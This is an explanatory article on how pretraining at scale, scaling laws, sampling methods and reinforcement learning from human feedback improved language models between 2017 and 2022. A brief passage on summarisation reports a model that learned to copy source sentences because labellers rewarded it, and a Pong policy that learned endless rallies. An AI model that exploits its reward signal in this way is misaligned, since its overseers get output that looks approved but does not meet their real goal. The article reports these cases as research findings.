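# How large-scale pretraining and reinforcement learning from human feedback improved language models

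## What pretraining and human feedback each train a model to do

A large language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text and can write by choosing among them. Between 2018 and 2022, these programs improved from producing passages that drifted off topic to answering requests in fluent prose. The improvement is usually attributed to two changes in training. Developers trained models on far more text with far more computation, in a stage called pretraining, and then trained them further on human judgements of their answers, chiefly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Pretraining trains a model to predict text that other people wrote, whatever that text is, while RLHF trains it to give answers that people like. A model can therefore get better at one of these tasks while getting worse at the other.

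### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, while text in other languages tends to break into smaller pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, for example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 50,000.

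Given some text, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the model reads "So long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and smaller probabilities to all other tokens. To write, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it drew "all", the model might then assign 0.77 to "the". The program stops when it draws a special token that marks the end of the response. A chatbot writes its reply this way, with each token depending on the user's prompt and the tokens already written.

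The probabilities come from a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Most large language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. It replaces each token with a vector (a list of perhaps a thousand numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention updates each vector with information from the vectors at earlier positions, weighting some more than others. Researchers have found parts of these networks that link a verb to its object, or "her" to an earlier "she". Further arithmetic then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

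Pretraining sets a model's parameters by training it to predict the next token in running text. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The text supplies the right answer at every step, so nobody has to label it. Current models often train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens of web pages, books and code, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026). Predicting the next token well takes more than grammar. A model can put a high probability on the right word after "The square root of 4 is" only if its parameters hold some arithmetic, and predicting the name after "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" requires a fact about literature.

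The usual measure of success is the pretraining loss: the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it did not train on. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N],

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the true first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the true second token after seeing the first, and so on. Suppose that a text has three tokens and the model gave them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss is about 1.39 nats (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Researchers often report the same quantity as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, which no model can reach on ordinary text,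 since writers have real choices. Confident mistakes are expensive: a true token to which the model gave one chance in a thousand adds 6.9 nats to the sum.

People are bad at predicting the next token. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 participants make 18,530 guesses at the next token of web text. The participants were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, was right 56% of the time, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Part of the gap exists because tokens are odd units, and it shrinks considerably if only whole words count. Any of the participants could presumably still have written a better letter than the 125-million-parameter model, so skill at predicting tokens is a poor measure of writing ability.

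### Why a base model may answer a request with more requests

A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Its response to a request depends on what tends to follow such requests in its training text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do what a user wants.

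The standard example is a prompt asking for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3's output, as published by OpenAI, was four more requests, beginning with one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction, because the prompt could easily come from a worksheet or a list of essay topics, where the next line is another item rather than an answer. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was guessing how the prompt would continue as "text on a random webpage".

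A different prompt can change the output without any change to the model. If the user writes "Q:", then a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, then "A:", the text resembles a page of questions and answers, and "Charles" becomes a likely next token. People who used GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021 spent a good deal of effort wording prompts in ways like this.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give two further examples. Asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote three more story requests. Asked a question about a piece of code, it listed four multiple-choice options without choosing one. They picked these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time, so at least in that case it was able to answer but did so unreliably.

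Base models have since become more flexible, which Lambert attributes to better mixtures of training data and an extra training stage late in pretraining. They still tend to keep continuing the text they are given. Given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A version with further training gave the name and the dates of the two terms, then stopped.

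### The usual order of training

Developers generally begin with pretraining, and everything after it is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the base model trains on example answers, many of them written by people. The objective is still next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but only the tokens of the answer count towards the loss. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model produces several answers to a prompt, people choose the better ones, and developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to those choices. They then train the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Unlike an example answer, a comparison also shows the model what not to write. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where an automatic test, such as the known solution to a mathematics problem, replaces human judgement. SFT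 followed by reinforcement learning on human comparisons became standard with the work of Ouyang and colleagues in 2022. By Lambert's count, recipes have since grown from roughly 10,000 example answers in that work to about a million in Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024. Other AI models now supply much of the feedback that people once gave.

### Fluency, usefulness and ability

When someone reports that a training method made a model "better", they may mean that its text reads better, that people like its answers more, or that its answers are right more often, and each of these is measured differently.

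Fluency means that text is grammatical, natural and coherent. Researchers often gauge it by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. They grade a model by how well it predicts a fixed human text, and grade generated text by how well a fixed scoring model predicts it. Generated text with low perplexity need not be good writing, because a sentence repeated ten times is extremely predictable. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, found perplexity unreliable for this reason, and found that the number of different words in a text tracked fluency more closely. For their main measure, they had a large model score each text 0, 1 or 2 for naturalness. It gave the same score as a human rater in 1,004 of 1,188 cases, which is decent agreement on a coarse scale.

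Good prose can also be hard to predict. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) gave 28 models the openings of published short stories and compared the author's next sentence with the model's own. Loss was about two to four times as high on the human sentences. Part of this gap arises because a model assigns high probability to its own samples, but a gap remained on a measure designed to cancel this advantage. It was wider in models with post-training than in their base versions. Fluent writing is therefore not quite the same as human-like writing. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base model came closest overall to the stylistic range of human English.

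Usefulness is a matter of judgement, and is commonly measured by win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. If judges prefer model A's answer to model B's on 70 of 100 prompts, A has a win rate of 70% against B. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent, the prompts and the judges. Ouyang and colleagues compared all their models with a single opponent of middling quality, and also asked for ratings from 1 to 7. The paid labellers who produced their training data agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Other people had written the prompts, so the labellers also had to infer what those people wanted.

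A model's ability to get tasks right is the easiest quality to score. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and the score is accuracy, the percentage answered correctly. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 fields, from medicine to law. For programming tasks, a test suite can replace the answer key. These scores are informative only if the problems were not in the training data.

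Improving a model on one of these measures often doesn't improve it on another. The clearest example is that training a model to be more useful can make it worse at predicting text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured the perplexity of several models before and after RLHF on nine collections of text. The RLHF versions were consistently worse predictors, even on chat transcripts and instruction data, the material closest to their intended use. Further training on the same kind of text as the test did not close the gap. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that perplexity rose by more than 4 in the chat version of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, although that version did better on conversational phrases.

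Li and colleagues suggest that a model with RLHF concentrates its probability on text it can reliably continue. When such a model writes, its most likely token has an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for a base model. This may help it keep a long answer coherent, but it leaves less probability for the many other ways people write. The explanation is plausible but not yet established. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) makes a simpler point that doesn't depend on it: next-token loss scores one token at a time, while nearly every evaluation judges the whole output.

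People also sometimes prefer answers that are incorrect. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a comparison from a public preference dataset of two answers to the question of whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The preferred answer falsely claims that Americans call all processed, bottled foods smoothies. It won because the alternative was just "Yes". Labelling instructions can also lead people to prefer worse answers. When Ouyang and colleagues asked their trained model what happens if one fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote a fluent paragraph saying that the outcome depends on too many factors to predict. They suspect they caused this by telling labellers to reward humility.

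Benchmarks cover only some of what people want. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' use of OpenAI's models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues also found that the training that raised their labellers' preference scores initially lowered accuracy on reading-comprehension and translation tests, which they call an alignment tax.

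A model can also have an ability that a test doesn't reveal. Benchmark prompts often include a few solved problems before the real one, which shows a base model the format and makes an answer the likely continuation. The same model may respond to a plain request with a list of further requests and lose nearly every comparison. If its win rate then jumps after post-training, the win rate alone is not enough to tell whether the model gained new ability or post-training made ability from pretraining easier to access.

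## Larger pretraining runs and fluent text, 2018 to 2022

Between 2018 and 2020 OpenAI released three base models, each much larger than the last and all similar in design. They provide most of the early evidence that models write more fluent text when they are pretrained on a larger scale.

*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes GPT-1 (2018) as a transformer with 12 layers. The model had roughly 100 million parameters and trained on about 7,000 unpublished books. Developers would then train such a model further on thousands of examples of a specific task. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). OpenAI collected the pages from links in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, a rough sign that someone found the page worth reading.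 GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

To assemble GPT-3's training text, Brown, Mann and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). They trained a classifier to recognise pages that resembled higher-quality collections, and kept 570 gigabytes, or about 410 billion tokens. They also added books, Wikipedia and web pages linked from Reddit, and sampled these more heavily. Training used 300 billion tokens in all, which included less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text but more than three passes through Wikipedia.

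Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a simple way to estimate it. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. So

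training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³, using a slightly lower parameter count. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about ten years to do this much computation. The figure for GPT-2 is less certain. Its 40 gigabytes of training text probably held nine or ten billion tokens, so one pass through them would have required about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, but OpenAI did not publish the number of passes.

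| Model | Parameters | Pretraining text | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | about 0.1 billion | about 7,000 books | about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of web pages | about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per pass |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly web pages | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP |

GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2 at predicting text. Perplexity fell from 35.8 to 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, a collection of text older than the modern web, and from 8.63 to 3.00 on LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The LAMBADA result is more relevant to whether a model stays on topic, because a reader needs the whole paragraph to guess the word. Brown and colleagues observed that GPT-3 still sometimes repeated itself, contradicted itself or lost coherence over longer passages.

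### Sampling and repetitive text

Some faults in early generated text came from how programs chose tokens from a model's probabilities. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods of choosing tokens by having a 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens.

The obvious method, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token every time. With this method, 74% of passages ended in a loop, repeating the same phrase at least three times in a row. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one overall. With 16 candidates, 29% of passages ended in a loop, compared with 0.28% of human passages. Each time a phrase is repeated, the model assigns a higher probability to repeating it again, so a loop tends to continue. Human writers do not choose the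 most predictable word at every step. The model's perplexity was 12.4 on human text but only 1.5 on its own greedy output.

Pure sampling, which draws each token according to the model's probabilities, avoided the loops but produced incoherent text with a perplexity of 22.7. At most points, nearly all the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are bad choices. Each has a tiny probability, but if these add up to 2% at each step, a 200-token passage has less than a 2% chance of avoiding all the bad tokens. One strange token then affects everything after it. GPT-2's continuation of a report about stranded whales included a made-up animal called the "umidauda".

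Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough for their combined probability to reach a chosen total such as 0.95. If the top three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.16, which add up to 0.96, the program keeps those three, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and draws from them. It keeps hundreds when many continuations are reasonable. Only 0.36% of passages generated this way ended in a loop, and perplexity was 13.1, close to the human figure. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97 on a measure that combines human ratings with a statistical measure of diversity, compared with 0.67 for pure sampling. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), Finlayson, Koller and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for its success. They proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that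 every remaining token is a possible continuation in real text.

With the same parameters, GPT-2 could therefore look broken or fairly fluent depending on the sampling method. If two models used different sampling methods, one seeming to write better is weak evidence that it is the better model.

### Telling generated news from real news

The most direct evidence that scale improves fluency is an experiment in which Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The models therefore differ in number of parameters and compute, but not in the amount of training text.

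"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the news site newser.com, none of which were in the training data, and had each model write an article for each one. Each prompt also contained three earlier news articles, because without them GPT-3 often treated the headline as a tweet and wrote replies to it. Each model generated five articles per headline, and a program kept the one closest in length to the original so that nobody could pick the best ones by hand.

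About 80 people in the United States took the quiz for each model. They read 25 articles of about 200 words, roughly half by people and half by the model, and rated on a five-step scale whether a person or the model wrote each one. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know" responses, so guessing would give 50%. For comparison, another group judged deliberately bad articles from a small model that was given no example articles and sampled more randomly.

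| Model that wrote the articles | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 86% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% |
| 350 million | 61% |
| 760 million | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% |
| 13 billion | 55% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 52% |

The 95% confidence interval for accuracy on GPT-3's articles runs from 49% to 54%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. In a second test with Reuters articles, where GPT-3's versions averaged about 500 words, accuracy was again 52%, compared with 88% for the deliberately bad model. People also spent longer on the larger models' articles, so lack of effort does not explain the decline in accuracy.

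The improvement was uneven. The 350-million-parameter model fooled people more often than the 760-million one. Most of the fall in people's accuracy had happened by 350 million parameters, and a model 500 times larger lowered it by only nine more points. The deliberately bad model was about as large as the smallest of the eight, so the ten-point gap between them reflects the prompt and the sampling rather than size.

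The experiment also covered only short news articles, and participants were told not to look anything up. The generated article that fooled the most people, with only 12% of judgements correct, was about a split in the United Methodist Church. It states that about a tenth of the members left in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church, but the Brethren actually merged with the Methodists that year. A test of whether text looks human cannot detect a fluent error like this.

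### Learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-3 could also perform many tasks after seeing a few examples of them in its prompt. If the prompt gives several English sentences, each followed by a French translation, and then one more English sentence, the most likely continuation is its French translation. Researchers call this few-shot learning, or in-context learning. The model's parameters do not change, so the examples have no effect once they are no longer in the prompt. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, enough for 10 to 100 examples of most tasks.

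On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. On Natural Questions, which are real questions with answers in Wikipedia, its accuracy rose from 14.6% with only an instruction to 29.9% with many examples. GPT-2 had scored 4%. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-2 mostly lacked the ability to do tasks from few or no examples. Larger models also gained more from the examples. On LAMBADA, examples in a fill-in-the-blank format raised GPT-3's accuracy by about 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20.

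Some abilities appeared rather suddenly as models grew. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit additions, while the 13-billion-parameter model solved only about half of the two-digit problems. GPT-3 doesn't seem to have memorised the answers, since Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. Some of its wrong answers also came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was doing some kind of calculation.

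It is harder to tell whether a model learns anything new from such examples. The model must have learned French during pretraining, so in translation the examples probably just indicate the task. The case for real learning is stronger with artificial puzzles. When GPT-3 had to recover a word with random punctuation between its letters, its accuracy rose from 8% with no examples to 67% with many. Brown and colleagues left the question open and suspected that the answer differs from task to task. Examples hardly helped with some other tasks, such as judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, where GPT-3 did about as well as random guessing.

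### How loss falls with scale

OpenAI had reason to expect that a model as large as GPT-3 would predict text better. Kaplan and colleagues had trained many transformers, with up to 1.5 billion parameters and on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and found that the pretraining loss followed simple formulas:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, when only the number of parameters N limits the model,

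loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, when only the number of training tokens D does,

loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, when only compute C does and the developer divides it well between parameters and tokens.

N excludes the parameters that convert tokens to vectors, and C is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. These formulas are power laws, so multiplying the input by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which would reduce a loss of 3.0 nats to about 2.67 and perplexity from 20 to about 14.5. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. GPT-3 and its smaller versions extended the compute trend by a factor of about a hundred, with only small deviations.

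The size of the network mattered much more than its shape. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones. That probably helps explain why transformers are better at staying on topic.

Power laws cannot hold indefinitely, because the loss on human text cannot reach zero. Kaplan and colleagues noted this and added that they had no solid theory of why the laws held. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the laws as local descriptions of the data, with slopes that can differ between settings.

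*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) suggests that more training data improves prediction partly because it lets a model use more of the preceding text. Tokens far apart in a text are only weakly related, and weaker relations take more text to detect. The paper estimates that learning relations across n tokens takes an amount of data proportional to n^(2β), where β measures how quickly the relations weaken with distance. A model trained on D tokens can therefore use a context of length proportional to D^(1/(2β)). Longer context reduces the remaining uncertainty about the next token in proportion to n^(−γ), so the avoidable part of the loss should shrink as D^(−γ/(2β)). Both γ and β come from measurements of language, and the prediction matched the learning curves of small GPT-2-style models.

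A lower loss does not show which tasks a model will do better. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth decline in loss could hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic is an example.

### Chinchilla and the balance between parameters and data

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues' results favoured the larger model, and they recommended using ten times the compute to train a model with about five times the parameters on only twice the tokens. Other developers also favoured larger models. By early 2022 several models had between 175 billion and 530 billion parameters, but most had been trained on about 300 billion tokens, the same amount as GPT-3.

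Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this was the wrong balance. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and estimated the best division in three ways. First, they trained models of many sizes for different lengths of time and noted which gave the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model's size within each. Third, they fitted a formula to the final losses:

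loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The 1.69 is an estimate of the unpredictability of text itself, the second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. The first two imply about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than two.

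Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons why their results differed from Kaplan and colleagues'. First, the adjustments to a model's parameters shrink on a schedule during training, and a model does best if the schedule ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, so the losses they measured partway through were higher than a run planned for that length would have reached. This distorted the apparent value of extra data. Second, many of their models were very small, and the best balance between model size and data shifts somewhat as models grow. In a test at 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model, close to their own recommendation, and it reached a lower loss than a 4.7-billion-parameter model, close to Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation.

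The larger test was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its opponent was Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The formula above predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99 for Gopher and 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94 with rounding for Chinchilla. Making the model smaller costs 0.03, but the extra data saves 0.09. Chinchilla also scored higher on nearly every benchmark:

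| Benchmark | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 fields) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

This is good evidence that GPT-3 and its successors had far too little training text for their size, though the comparison is imperfect. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the compute as equal, but the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher. Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm and a slightly different mixture of text, and the comparison includes only these two large runs.

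The constants in the formula are less certain than the general rule. For a model with 67 billion parameters, the recommended number of training tokens is 4.1 trillion under the third method and between 1.5 and 1.7 trillion under the other two. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit from partly reconstructed data, found the published confidence intervals implausibly narrow. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) adds that the best formula may depend on the network design, the range of sizes and the cost of running the finished model. Running costs have become a common reason to train on more than 20 tokens per parameter, since smaller models cost less to run.

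### What size did not fix

Despite its size, GPT-3 did not reliably follow plain requests, such as the one about the moon landing. Ouyang and colleagues later found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback over GPT-3's.

Larger models seemed at first to be less truthful. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. In most model families the largest model was among the least truthful, and in one family it was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 replied only that you smash a mirror, while the 175-billion-parameter version replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. The largest GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers,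 with 58% of its answers true, the highest score of any model tested, compared with 94% for a person.

Lin and colleagues argue that larger models were less truthful because a better predictor of human text is also better at reproducing people's false beliefs. They had discarded many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, which might have made the remaining ones hard for GPT-3 in particular, but two results count against this as the cause of the decline. A different family of models, which they had not used to select questions, showed the same decline. And when they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. The scoring favoured small models somewhat, because it counted an uninformative answer or "No comment" as true, but larger models also did worse when they had to choose among set answers.

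Within a year, Chinchilla became an important exception to this pattern. It scored 43.6% on TruthfulQA without examples, compared with 29.5% for Gopher, even though its lower loss meant that it predicted human text better. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that better pretraining alone could bring large improvements. The claim that larger models are less truthful is best read as a finding about certain base models of 2021. Developers have since changed the balance of pretraining and the training that follows it, and current models long ago passed the benchmark scores of GPT-3 and Chinchilla.

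Brown and colleagues expected that training on prediction alone would reach its limits. The pretraining objective gives every token equal weight, whether or not it matters to the reader, and a useful assistant has to pursue a goal rather than continue a text. They suggested several remedies, including learning the objective from people, which some of their colleagues at OpenAI had already begun to try.

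## Learning from human comparisons, from simulated robots to summaries, 2017 to 2020

The method OpenAI used to learn an objective from people began with simulated robots and video games. In reinforcement learning, a program called a policy tries actions, and training makes actions that earn high rewards more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good summary or a graceful backflip, so the reward for tasks like these has to come from people.

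### Why people compare answers

People can teach a task by demonstration only if they can do it themselves. It is hard to show a one-legged simulated robot how to do a backflip, but almost anyone can tell which of two video clips looks more like a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to make this kind of choice.

People could instead score each attempt, but Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked for ratings from 1 to 10 and gave up on them. Even careful labellers used the scale differently from one another, and scores drifted during training as labellers got used to the model's changing output. When most scores were 7 or 8, a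 careless labeller could also pass the quality checks by always giving one of those. A comparison contains less information than a good rating, but it doesn't require labellers to use a scale in the same way.

Comparisons are also quick. Christiano and colleagues' clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors needed three to five seconds to judge a pair. But a policy may need thousands of hours of practice, more than anyone can watch. The researchers therefore had people judge less than 1% of what the policy did, and used a reward model fitted to those choices to score the rest.

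With 700 human comparisons per task, learning from comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, even though the policy never received the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons per game, it did well on some of the seven Atari games tested, but on Qbert it never learned to beat the first level from human feedback. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

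The timing of the comparisons mattered. If people made all of them at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. On Pong, the policy then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

### Summaries that copied

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers read four continuations of a text and chose the best. This worked well for style. In one task, labellers picked the happiest continuation of a passage from a novel. After the model was trained on 5,000 of these comparisons, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

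Summarizing text was harder. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons for each of two sources, Reddit posts and news articles. The resulting model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, though it skipped greetings and other preamble. Labellers still preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles, but they liked the text's first three sentences even better.

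Copying made it easy for the model trained on human comparisons to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 of its Reddit summaries and 30 of its news summaries, 26 and 29 respectively made only claims that the original text supported. The figures for a model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human summaries were 8 and 19, because it paraphrased and often mixed up names. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Checking whether a sentence appears in the original is also much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is true, so labellers could save time by relying on that check. The model learned to produce what the labellers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. The researchers agreed with one another about the best of four summaries around 60% of the time, but with the labellers less than half the time.

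### Collecting pairs and fitting the reward model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to summaries with larger models and much more careful labelling. Ouyang and colleagues later applied nearly the same procedure to general requests.

Stiennon and colleagues started with base models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, similar in design to GPT-3. They trained these with SFT on Reddit posts that included the writer's own short summary, labelled "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". The filtered collection had 123,169 posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens.

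In the first step, labellers compared pairs of summaries of the same post. The summaries came from the SFT model, later versions of the policy and the people who wrote the posts. Labellers first read each summary without the post and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the original. They then chose the better summary and rated their confidence on a nine-point scale. The researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. They collected 64,832 comparisons. On a subset that the researchers also judged, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Most of the remaining disagreement therefore probably arose because the choices were difficult rather than because labellers misunderstood the task.

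The second step is to fit the reward model. This was a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer, which returns a single number r(x, y) for a post x and a summary y. For each comparison, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z),

y₁ is the summary the labeller chose and y₂ is the other one. The function σ, called the logistic function, converts the gap between the two rewards into a predicted probability that a labeller will choose y₁. A gap of 0 predicts 50%, a gap of 1 predicts 73% and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Suppose the reward model scores one summary 1 point above another. If the labeller chose the higher-scoring summary, the loss is 0.31, and if the labeller chose the other, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons.

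Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict the chance of winning from the difference between two players' ratings, and a reward gap of 1 is equivalent to about 174 Elo points. Only gaps between rewards affect the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scale so that the summaries people wrote of their own posts had an average reward of 0. A summary with a reward of 2.0 should then beat one with that average reward about 88% of the time.

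### Training the policy

In the third step, the policy starts as another copy of the SFT model and learns to write summaries that the reward model scores highly. The full reward also includes a deduction, the KL penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes summary y for post x, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The SFT model's probability for the same summary is π₀(y|x), and β is the penalty weight, 0.05 in the main runs. Suppose a summary has a reward of 2.0 and the logarithm of the probability ratio is 10. The policy is then about 22,000 times as likely as the SFT model to write this summary. The penalty is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which leaves a reward of 1.5. Small differences in token probabilities multiply to produce such a large ratio. In a 40-token summary, each token only has to be 1.28 times as probable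 on average.

The average of this logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It ended at 18 for the smaller model and 14 for the larger, so the penalty lowered their reward by about 0.9 and 0.7 points.

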